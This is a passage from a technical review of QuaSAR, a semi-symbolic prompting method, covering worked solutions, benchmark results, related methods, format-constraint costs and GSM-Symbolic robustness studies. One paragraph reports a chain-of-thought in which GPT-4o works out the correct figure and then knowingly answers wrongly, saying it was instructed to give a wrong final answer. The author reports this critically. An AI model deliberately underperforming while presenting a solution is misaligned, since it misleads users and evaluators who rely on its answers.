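A fog bank takes 75 minutes to cover every 10 miles of a city. The wind speed will halve in one hour. The city is 72 miles across. How many minutes will the fog take to cover a quarter of it?

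In the abstraction step, GPT-4o defines FogTime(d, t) as the time t that the fog takes to cover a distance d. It then lists the quantities:

- d_total = 72 miles
- d_target = 72 ÷ 4 = 18 miles
- v_initial = 10 ÷ 75 = 2/15 of a mile per minute
- t_wind_halving = 60 minutes
- v_halved = 1/15 of a mile per minute

It writes two English sentences under "constants", one stating that the wind speed halves after exactly 60 minutes and the other that the speed stays the same within each period.

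The formalisation splits the journey into two phases. In the first 60 minutes, the fog covers

d₁ = v_initial × 60 = 8 miles

If the target distance d is no more than 8 miles, the time is d ÷ v_initial. Otherwise, the fog covers the remaining distance, d₂ = d − d₁, at the lower speed in time t₂, and the total time is 60 + t₂.

In the explanation, GPT-4o compares 18 miles with 8 and finds that 10 miles remain. It calculates

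t₂ = 10 ÷ (1/15) = 150 minutes

and adds the first hour to get 60 + 150 = 210. The answering step gives 210 minutes, which is correct.

The most important step comes early and is written in words, so a person checking only the algebra would miss it. In the question, the *wind* speed halves, but the abstraction defines v_halved as the speed of the *fog*. This is reasonable, and the expected answer depends on it, but it is not identified as an assumption in GPT-4o's output.

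The paper prints a chain-of-thought answer to the same problem beside this one. GPT-4o correctly works out that 18 miles would take 135 minutes at the original speed. It then writes that it will ignore the change in wind speed because it has been "instructed to provide the wrong final answer", and answers 150. Whether the prompt contained such an instruction or the model invented it, the pair is not a fair comparison of the two methods.

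A fair chain of thought could solve the problem in three sentences, without the symbols. The fog covers 8 miles in the first hour. The other 10 miles take 150 minutes at half speed. The total is 210 minutes. But listing the change of speed at 60 minutes before starting the calculation may make that change harder to overlook.

### How partial the formalisation is

Ranaldi and colleagues describe QuaSAR as formalising only the relevant parts of a problem, but its prompt requires more. It instructs the model not to omit any details from the abstraction, and then to give the exact formalisation of every predicate, variable and constant it has listed. Only the word "relevant" in the first instruction limits how much the model formalises.

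In the fog-bank solution, every number in the question gets a symbol or appears in an equation. The definitions, the two assumptions labelled as constants and the comparison between the phases are wholly or partly in English. The formalisation therefore covers nearly everything, but its notation is too loose for a solver. For example, GPT-4o calls FogTime a predicate but never uses it in a calculation.

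The symbols also keep much of the subject matter. Names such as FogTime and v_halved are easy to read because they show what they stand for. This does no harm in a problem about fog, where the model has no strong belief about the answer. But in a syllogism, a predicate called Mammal(x) could bring in the same beliefs as the word "mammal". The letters A, B and C would hide the content better, but the prompt doesn't require neutral names. The paper's appendix only has solutions to mathematical word problems, so it doesn't show how QuaSAR handles a believable but invalid argument.

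No external program checks any of the four steps. The third instruction only asks the model to check that its own formalisation is correct. In the fog-bank solution, the printed formula for the second phase is t₂ = d₂ × v_halved, although time is distance *divided* by speed. The explanation then divides without mentioning the difference. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o did write the formula that way, an interpreter running it would have calculated 40 seconds for the second phase.

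The main practical advantage of not using a solver is that the model can recover from such a slip. Because it can recover, a correct answer doesn't show that the formalisation was correct, or even that the model used it.

### Training smaller models on QuaSAR solutions

Small models often follow the four-step prompt badly, and on many benchmarks they do worse with it than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Ranaldi and colleagues therefore also use QuaSAR to produce training data. GPT-4o solves problems with the QuaSAR prompt. The researchers then discard solutions whose final answer is wrong and train smaller models on the rest. The smaller models are Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion.

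The training objective is to maximise the average of

log [p(α | Q) × p(Y | α, Q)]

where α is GPT-4o's four steps joined into one text and Y is the target answer. The first factor trains the small model to write the steps, and the second trains it to give the answer after them. This is the ordinary way to train a model on worked solutions, and only the format of the solutions is new. Nothing in the objective requires the answer to depend on the steps.

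For comparison, the researchers trained separate copies of the models on ordinary chains of thought and plain answers that GPT-4o also produced for the same problems. This controls for the possibility that any improvement from QuaSAR solutions comes only from imitating a stronger model.

The training problems come from two sets of word problems (AQuA and GSM8K), a set of olympiad problems, and DROP, which asks questions about passages that often require counting or arithmetic. According to the paper's text, discarding wrong answers removed about half of the solutions. According to its table, it removed about two thirds, leaving about 6,900 correct solutions out of 22,000. The researchers used 2,400 of the correct ones. The counts for the separate datasets don't add up to these totals, so all the figures are rough.

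The count for GSM8K is particularly odd because only 2,040 of 6,000 solutions (34%) passed, although GPT-4o got 96.5% of the GSM8K test questions right with the same prompt. The filter required an exact match with the target text, which may explain the low pass rate. Applied literally, this rule would reject "210 minutes" where the target is "210". It would discard correct solutions but wouldn't accept wrong answers.

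Ranaldi and colleagues write that they used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to verify that the remaining solutions contained all the essential steps correctly. But under the prompt they cite for this check, the model judges only whether the generated answer is the same as the target answer. If they used the prompt as printed, a solution with a wrong step and a right answer would have passed and become a training example.

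### Other ways to divide the work

*To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) separates symbolic problem-solving into planning (writing a specification of the problem) and execution (deriving the answer from that specification). Either a language model or a solver can derive the answer. QuaSAR and four related methods leave this step to the model, but they formalise different things.

| Method | What becomes symbolic | What stays in words | Who derives the answer |
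|---|---|---|---|
| QuaSAR | The quantities and relations that the model lists | Definitions, assumptions and links between steps | The same model |
| CoMAT | Quantities, rules, facts and usually the question | Comments on the calculation | The same model |
| SymbCoT | All the premises and the question | The original text, kept beside the formulas | The same model, which also checks the result |
| FLARE | Facts and rules, as a computer program | The plan | The same model, imitating a run of the program |
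| Symbolic-Aided CoT | The steps of inference | The rules and the question | The same model |
| Logic-LM | All the premises and the question | Nothing that the solver uses | A symbolic solver |

CoMAT is the closest to QuaSAR. The model defines the variables, writes the rules that connect them, lists the facts and puts the question into symbols, and then solves the problem step by step. In one example, a venue sells 50,000 tickets for $6,500,000. VIP tickets cost $250 and regular ones $100, and the question is how many VIP tickets it sold. With *v* for VIP tickets and *r* for regular ones, the model writes

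*v* + *r* = 50,000

250*v* + 100*r* = 6,500,000

and finds that *v* = 10,000. On multiple-choice questions, it derives its answer before matching it to an option. Leang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may leave the question itself in ordinary language.

Ranaldi and colleagues present QuaSAR's single prompt as an advantage over CoMAT and FLARE. FLARE does use several prompts, but CoMAT seems to need only one, since Leang and colleagues tested its components by deleting steps from "the CoMAT prompt". CoMAT and QuaSAR therefore differ mostly in the wording of their instructions and the range of problems they were applied to. Leang and colleagues tested CoMAT only on mathematics.

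One olympiad problem shows what the model gains and loses without a solver. Xenia thinks of a whole number up to 5,000, and the question is how many moves Sergey needs to be sure of finding it from certain clues about remainders. Faithful CoT produced a program that would crash because it tries to take the logarithm of zero. CoMAT gave the right answer, 2, but after defining the remainders in symbols, the model asserted that one move could narrow down the possibilities and another could identify the number, without showing how. A user would notice the crash, but CoMAT's answer looks like a solution.

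Leang and colleagues also asked six people to rate how easy it would be to find errors in CoMAT and chain-of-thought solutions to five problems. On a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings average 7.8 for CoMAT and 6.2 for chain of thought. However, every correct solution was rated higher than every wrong one, and CoMAT solved three problems correctly while chain of thought solved two. The ratings may therefore partly measure whether a solution was right.

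SymbCoT formalises much more of the problem than QuaSAR does. In *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024) have a model translate the premises and the question into first-order logic or a constraint notation, plan a derivation, carry it out, and verify both the translation and the reasoning. According to the SymbCoT project page, all these parts are prompts to the same language model, which makes SymbCoT similar to Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM without the solver. The model can therefore misapply the rules even if its translation is correct.

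The verifier may catch such mistakes, but it isn't independent. *SymStep* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier method in which a model checked its own steps, noting that errors can go undetected and accumulate. A model that misreads a premise when translating it may misread it the same way when checking the translation.

*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) is designed for questions that are hard to formalise strictly, such as whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. The model writes a plan in English and then a program in Prolog, a language for facts and logical rules. It then simulates running the program in text, including dead ends, and gives its answer. The program doesn't have to work, because the answer doesn't come from running it.

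The researchers run the Prolog program afterwards to measure faithfulness. They compare Prolog's record of its search with the model's imitation, line by line. They also look for facts that appear in the imitation but not in the program, which the model may have invented, and for facts in the program that the model never used. On average, 67% of the programs ran. Models whose imitations matched Prolog's record more closely tended to be more accurate.

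This measures how closely a model follows its own program, which is a narrower question than whether the written steps produced its answer. A perfect match isn't clearly desirable, because the model would repeat the program's mistakes. Arakelyan and colleagues found that executing the code gave the right answer in only 47% of cases on average, so some of FLARE's accuracy probably comes from departing from the program.

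Symbolic-Aided CoT does almost the reverse of QuaSAR. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, leave the content in English and use symbols for the steps of inference. The prompt numbers each rule and includes worked examples that show the model how to select a rule, apply it and update a list of known facts. A simplified, invented example would be:

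```
Rule1: Anne is kind.
Rule2: Kind people are patient.
KB = {Anne is kind}
F(KB(Anne is kind), Rule2) => Anne is patient
KB = {Anne is kind, Anne is patient}
Validate(Anne is patient) = True
```

KB is the "knowledge base", the list of facts established so far, and F is the operation of applying a rule to them.

By QuaSAR's reasoning, this format should do little about content bias because it keeps the nouns. But having to name a rule for each step may still keep out background knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues describe a question about the tennis player Novak Djokovic in which ordinary chains of thought tended to add that he is famous and an athlete, although the premises did not say so. With Symbolic-Aided CoT, the model kept to the rules it had been given. Nguyen and colleagues observed this in individual cases but did not measure the effect. All three open-weight models they tested did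 slightly or clearly worse with this format than with ordinary chains of thought on FOLIO, the dataset that contains the question.

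## How accurate QuaSAR is, on mathematics and on clinical trial reports

On a set of mostly mathematical benchmarks, large models answered more questions correctly with QuaSAR than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. A later study with some of the same authors found the opposite on clinical trial reports.

### Large models on seven benchmarks

Ranaldi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Their baseline was Kojima and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, which has no worked examples. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the paper's figures.

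| Benchmark | GPT-4o, CoT | GPT-4o, QuaSAR | Llama, CoT | Llama, QuaSAR | Qwen, CoT | Qwen, QuaSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 84.3% | 87.4% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.5% | 96.5% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 90.3% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 84.3% |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected exam questions) | 88.1% | 90.2% | 82.0% | 85.7% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
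| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 41.8% | 44.6% | 22.8% | 38.2% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.2% | 55.4% | 41.9% | 49.2% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on passages) | 84.2% | 88.9% | 80.2% | 88.0% | 64.0% | 69.0% |
| **Average** | **76.2%** | **80.0%** | **67.4%** | **73.3%** | **65.1%** | **69.3%** |

QuaSAR did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The average gain was 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 6.0 for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. Llama's average includes a gain of 15.4 points on OlympiadBench, and the average would be 4.4 without that benchmark.

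In the paper's introduction, Ranaldi and colleagues give GPT-4o's average gain over chain-of-thought prompting as 8%. Their table doesn't support this, since GPT-4o's largest gain on any benchmark is 6.7 points, on SVAMP. The 8% doesn't match a relative increase either, because going from 76.2% to 80.0% is an increase of about 5%.

Some of the individual gains are small. GPT-4o's gain of 5.2 points on GPQA, for example, is about ten questions out of 198. The table has no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain 20 out of 21 results in the same direction.

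GPT-4o gained less on three benchmarks in the paper's appendix: 2.7 points on MATH (competition mathematics), 2.4 on MGSM (word problems in several languages) and 0.6 on XCOPA (everyday cause and effect, also in several languages).

CoMAT also starts with symbols, but with GPT-4o it scored slightly below chain-of-thought prompting on three of the four benchmarks for which the table gives its score, and averaged 0.7 points lower. Writing symbols first may therefore not be enough to explain QuaSAR's gains. The comparison is loose, though, because the CoMAT figures may come from Leang and colleagues' own experiments.

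### What removing the steps can show

Ranaldi and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which parts of QuaSAR matter. They removed steps from the prompt and tested GPT-4o again on five of the benchmarks. These are the average changes they report, some of which differ by up to 0.3 points from the actual averages of the columns they summarise.

| Steps removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
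| Abstraction | −1.8 |
| Formalisation | −3.5 |
| Explanation | −3.4 |
| Answering | −2.5 |
| Abstraction and formalisation | −3.2 |
| Explanation and answering | −2.8 |

Removing formalisation did the most harm, which fits the idea that symbols help. But removing it also made the output shorter, and the model no longer restated the problem in any form. The prompt may also have stopped making sense, because the instruction for the explanation refers to "the formalisation in s2". The researchers don't report whether they reworded this instruction when they removed s2.

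The result for the answering step, which only restates the answer, is harder to reconcile with that idea. Removing the step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while QuaSAR's average lead over chain-of-thought prompting on these five benchmarks is only 3.0 points. On MMLU-Redux, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, which would put QuaSAR behind chain-of-thought prompting. Some of QuaSAR's advantage may therefore come from answers that are easier to mark. However, the chain-of-thought solutions printed in the paper also end with a labelled final answer, so the baseline's answers may have been about as easy to mark.

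It is also odd that removing both the explanation and the answer lowered accuracy less than removing only the explanation. GPT-4o probably solves the problem somewhere in its output whether or not the prompt has a step for it.

A better test of whether the symbols help would be a prompt that asks for the same steps at the same length in ordinary English. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help. But a plain list of the quantities in a problem might help as much as a list of symbols.

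Ranaldi and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's steps by hand on some problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K problems. They found errors in 8% of abstractions, 12% of formalisations, 16% of explanations and 6% of answers, and give a total failure rate of 36%. This seems to be a calculation and not a count of wrong answers, because it is what four independent steps would produce if any error spoiled the result:

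1 − (0.92 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.94) = 0.36

GPT-4o with QuaSAR answered 96.5% of all the GSM-Symbolic problems correctly. Either the hand-checked problems were much harder than the rest, or many solutions with a faulty step still reached the right answer.

### Smaller models, prompted and trained

Smaller models gained nothing on average from the QuaSAR prompt. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 77.2% on GSM8K with QuaSAR and 80.4% with chain-of-thought prompting. Across four small models and seven benchmarks, QuaSAR did worse in 19 of 28 comparisons. (This count uses the full results in the paper's appendix, which differ in a few places from the main table.)

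Training worked better. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, calculated from the same appendix.

| Model | CoT prompt | QuaSAR prompt | Trained on CoT solutions | Trained on QuaSAR solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.4% | 55.3% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-1B | 41.8% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.1% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 50.3% |

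Models trained on QuaSAR solutions beat those trained on chain-of-thought solutions in 27 of 28 comparisons, all except Qwen2-7B on AQuA. Their average lead was 2.6 points on SVAMP, MMLU-Redux and GPQA, even though none of the training problems came from those three benchmarks.

One result distorts the averages for Qwen2-7B. On OlympiadBench, the model scored 9.8% with the chain-of-thought prompt, below its score with direct answers, and 27.8% with QuaSAR. After training, the scores were 11.7% and 35.6%. QuaSAR is unlikely to almost triple the competition mathematics score of a model that does worse with it on every other benchmark, so the marking software may have missed correct chain-of-thought answers. Without OlympiadBench, QuaSAR's average lead over chain-of-thought after training shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.6.

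The selection of training problems may also have favoured QuaSAR. GPT-4o had solved all of them correctly with the QuaSAR prompt, but Ranaldi and colleagues don't say that they discarded chain-of-thought solutions with wrong answers. If they kept those solutions, the comparison models were trained on some incorrect examples.

Ablating the training data gave similar results to ablating the prompt. The models did worse when the training solutions lacked the formalisation or the explanation, and lost about four points on average when the four steps were in random order. Order would probably matter for an ordinary chain of thought too, because shuffling sometimes puts the answer before the reasoning.

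On GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3-8B needed only half of the QuaSAR training examples to do better than with other kinds of training, and Qwen2-7B needed only a quarter.

### Clinical trial reports

*Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) applies QuaSAR to a very different task. All three people who wrote the published QuaSAR paper also worked on this one, so an unfavourable result is unlikely to come from hostility to the method or from misunderstanding it.

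One test of QuaSAR used NLI4CT, a dataset that pairs passages from clinical trial reports with statements about them. The model has to decide whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). One statement is that a trial excludes patients with a vitamin D deficiency. The passage lists a low blood level of 25OHD as a condition for joining. Since a low level indicates a deficiency, the right answer is "contradiction". A model can write *excluded(trial, condition)* and still get this wrong if it fails to link 25OHD to vitamin D.

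The study compared direct answers with four reasoning prompts. Two were chain of thought and a slightly reworded version of QuaSAR. The others were:

- **Self-critique:** the model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a final version.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. In this study, the actions were only checks of the passage, which the model simulated in its text.

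Jullien and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. For each style, they then trained a separate copy of each small model on 500 solutions written in that style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. They trained the copies with LoRA, a method that takes little compute, adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

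The study measures performance mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

precision = correct "entailment" answers ÷ all "entailment" answers

recall = correct "entailment" answers ÷ all pairs where "entailment" is right

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose "entailment" is the correct answer for 100 pairs, and a model gives that answer 80 times, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, its recall is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. The study calculates F1 the same way for "contradiction" and reports the average of the two F1 scores. The table's figures for small models are averages calculated from the study's results.

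| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Small models, untrained | Small models, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.800 | 0.591 | 0.677 |
| ReAct | 0.798 | 0.584 | 0.663 |
| Self-critique | 0.780 | 0.542 | 0.642 |
| QuaSAR | 0.759 | 0.522 | 0.640 |
| Direct answer | 0.643 | 0.535 | 0.514 |

QuaSAR had the lowest F1 of the four reasoning prompts in every column. In untrained small models, it did slightly worse than no reasoning. Training helped QuaSAR more than any other prompt, but three of the four small models were still better after training on chains of thought. So the training advantage that Ranaldi and colleagues found on mathematics didn't carry over to this task.

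With GPT-4o-mini, QuaSAR had the highest precision of all the prompts (0.832) but a recall of only 0.727. The model seems to have answered "entailment" sparingly, so those answers were usually right, but it missed many cases of entailment. Jullien and colleagues suggest that users could choose a prompt based on which kind of error matters more.

However, this pattern isn't reliable. In all four untrained small models, QuaSAR had higher recall than precision. The precision and recall figures for GPT-4o-mini also don't match the reported accuracy. With equal numbers of the two labels, a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.727 would give an accuracy of about 79%, but the study reports 76.0%. For self-critique, the same calculation gives about 70%, but the study reports 78.4%.

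QuaSAR did better on questions that required several steps of arithmetic. On these, the trained small models had an average F1 of 0.628 with QuaSAR, 0.608 with ReAct and 0.607 with chain of thought. This would fit QuaSAR's good results on mathematics, but the difference is small and there were only 95 such test items. GPT-4o-mini also did better on them with chain of thought (0.810) than with QuaSAR (0.767).

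On two other medical tasks, QuaSAR did about as well as chain of thought. On 400 pairs from MedNLI, which contains sentences from doctors' notes, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.799 with both methods. On 400 pairs from a task that matches patients with trials, it had an F1 of 0.690 with QuaSAR and 0.692 with chain of thought.

### The cost of a required format

Jullien and colleagues suggest that QuaSAR scores low because the model has to plan more, keep track of links between distant parts of its output, and meet tighter requirements on what it writes. They didn't test these three reasons separately.

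Their data give some support to the last explanation. On average, the untrained small models gave a usable label in 81% of their QuaSAR responses and 98% of their chain-of-thought responses. After training, the QuaSAR figure rose to 99%. But GPT-4o-mini always gave a usable label and still did worse with QuaSAR, so malformed answers can't be the whole explanation.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that requiring models to answer in a format such as JSON often harmed their reasoning. JSON puts each piece of information under a fixed label, where a program can find it. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in ordinary text and 74.7% when simply asked for JSON, but 49.3% when it also had to use a specified set of fields. Format requirements did less harm on classification tasks and sometimes helped.

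Part of the harm from a required format can come from putting the answer before the reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo always did this on a task about the last letters of words when a setting forced it to produce JSON. QuaSAR avoids this problem because its answer comes last.

The loss of accuracy from using a format also depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average when they had to use a format, and most of that loss came from the request itself. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format but no software enforced it.

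Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used the kind of comparison that is missing for QuaSAR. One prompt asked for a detailed analysis in JSON, and another asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. These are the results on difficult competition problems:

| Model | Short CoT prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
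| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by about eight points even without JSON, and requiring JSON lowered them by much more. Haiku scored low mostly because its output length was limited, and its score rose to 84.0% when Fan quadrupled the limit. GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem, and a longer limit barely helped it. Fan's explanation is that following a format and solving a problem compete for the same limited capacity. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes a similar argument for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, for which following a rigid format may be a considerable part of the work.

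These effects are not universal. Fan cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

These results don't apply directly to QuaSAR, because its notation is much looser than JSON and its symbols are meant to help with the reasoning. But they could explain why GPT-4o gained from the QuaSAR prompt while small models did not.

Lee and colleagues, like Fan, recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely first and then put the result into the required format. QuaSAR can't easily adopt this remedy because its symbols are meant to guide the reasoning, so it has to formalise the problem first.

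### Replications and reasoning models

No independent group appears to have published a replication of QuaSAR's accuracy results. Nobody seems to have published a test of QuaSAR on the large reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 either.

The closest evidence comes from two small reasoning models in the clinical study, and both did worse with QuaSAR than with chain of thought. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had an F1 of 0.598 with QuaSAR and 0.680 with chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had 0.479 and 0.562. After training, both models still scored lower with QuaSAR, but by less.

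These models have 3.8 and 1.5 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the largest ones. A large reasoning model might follow the format easily, because it can work through the problem before it begins the four steps. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reasoning first removed most of the loss of accuracy caused by a format on mathematics and science. But the model may then have solved the problem in words before it writes any symbols, in which case the symbols would contribute little. A useful test would also need harder problems than GSM8K, where GPT-4o already scored 94.5% without QuaSAR.

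## The same problems with new numbers, names or answer order

Changing apples to pears in a school word problem, or the number 23 to 31, should not make it harder. If a model solves one version and fails the other, it may have memorised the first or relied on something irrelevant to the solution. Researchers test for this with adversarial variants of word problems, much as Bansal and colleagues did with logic problems.

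### From a word problem to a template

GSM8K is so widely used that its test questions may have ended up in models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the 1,319 test questions into templates to generate new questions of the same kind.

In one question, slightly reworded here, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. The task is to find how many balls are in the tube. To make a template, the researchers replace each number with a variable, give each variable a range, and write a formula for the answer. They also add any conditions the problem needs, such as that a division must give a whole number. A program then picks the values. The two variants in this table are invented, but their numbers fall within the published ranges.

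| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | All toys | Bouncy balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Template | *x* (5–100) | *y* (5–100) | *z* (5–100) | *t* (100–500) | *t* − *x* − *y* − *z* (85–200) |
| Variant 1 | 40 | 25 | 60 | 250 | 125 |
| Variant 2 | 72 | 18 | 41 | 280 | 149 |

Names of people, foods and places can change in the same way. The steps of the solution stay the same in every version.

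Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates and arranged them into 50 tests, each with one variant from every template. They gave the tests to 25 models, using chain-of-thought prompts with eight worked examples.

They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for example, they added another price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. The extra steps make the problem harder for anyone, so these variants are not adversarial. In another version, GSM-NoOp, the added clause seems relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of six models.

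| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

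Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The results for new names and numbers only weakly support such a broad conclusion, since GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed and Llama's rose slightly. The published figures also seem to contain a copying error, since in five pairs of related models, including Gemma2-9b and Gemma2-9b-it, both models have exactly the same average and spread on the variants.

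### How much of the drop is real

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that a model's score varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model answers each of *n* questions correctly with probability *p*, its score has a standard deviation of

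√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For GPT-4o, with *p* = 0.949 and *n* = 100, the formula gives a spread of 2.2 percentage points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 1.9. For Gemma2-9b-it, the formula gives 4.1, and they measured 3.0. The scores varied less than the formula predicts, probably because a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others.

The critics also argued that the variants were harder than the originals. In the toy problem, the template can't produce the original question, because 62 is below the range for the total and 14 is below the range for the answer. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths to estimate how often it would get all three operations in the toy problem right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges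 that include the original values. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the ranges made a difference of less than one point.

Arithmetic errors probably don't explain the whole drop in every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution contains four equations, the difference between these rates would lower accuracy by a little over two percentage points, but the model lost about eight.

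In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They argued instead that a model that really understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard. This is a fair criticism of the model's consistency, since changing the names doesn't change the arithmetic. But it doesn't show that accuracy is lower on the variants overall, and a model can reason and still make occasional mistakes.

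Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. In their statistical analysis, they treated the 50 variants of a question as related rather than independent. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

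With only 100 original questions, a significance test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop. The fairest reading is that some small models from 2023 and 2024 did worse on the variants, for different reasons, and that the original paper overstated how general this was.

Długosz and colleagues tried a prompt that resembles QuaSAR's abstraction step without the symbols. Its worked examples list the known quantities under "Given", state the goal under "To find", and then solve the problem in ordinary English. Gemma-2b, the smallest model with a significant drop, still had one when the researchers only reworded the examples, but not when they used this layout. This is weak evidence, because in the original study the model solved only about a tenth of the problems in either form. With Meta-Llama-3-8B, the layout lowered accuracy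 sharply and produced many empty answers, much as QuaSAR's required format did with some small models.

### A clause that should change nothing

Adding irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing Llama3-8B eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no extra clause, did not help it, although this helped some weaker models.

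*GSM-NoOp* has an obvious weakness as a test of reasoning, because people don't usually mention details for no reason. A reader might think the small kiwis shouldn't count. A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), describes an attempt to separate such readings from real mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 variants. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed.

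The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all 945 clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study, but with the 117 clauses that passed the check, the drop was 0 to 2 points and not statistically significant for any model. A second check by Claude Opus, which kept 36% of the clauses, gave the same result.

A sample of 117 is large enough to rule out a drop of thirty points, but not one of three or four. The filter is a bigger concern, because a clause that misleads language models is also likely to look ambiguous to the language model that checks it. The filter may therefore have removed fair questions along with unfair ones. For example, it rejected the clause that the same bags had contained 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore if the question were about the present.

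Some of the original errors are hard to defend as reasonable readings of the problem. In another GSM-NoOp problem, the question is how much Liam should pay now for school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices. The extra clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, an older model that the original study had tested, so the choice of clauses must explain much of the change. This counts against the post's conclusion that the findings of 2024 no longer describe the best models. The post is still good evidence that an extra clause does not always mislead GPT-4o or the two Claude models. Stronger models have come out since.

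### QuaSAR's robustness results

Ranaldi and colleagues tested QuaSAR's robustness by shuffling the answer options in MMLU-Redux and by using GSM-Symbolic with a perturbation that their table labels only "2nd choice". Each cell below gives a model's accuracy before and after the change, with the difference in points.

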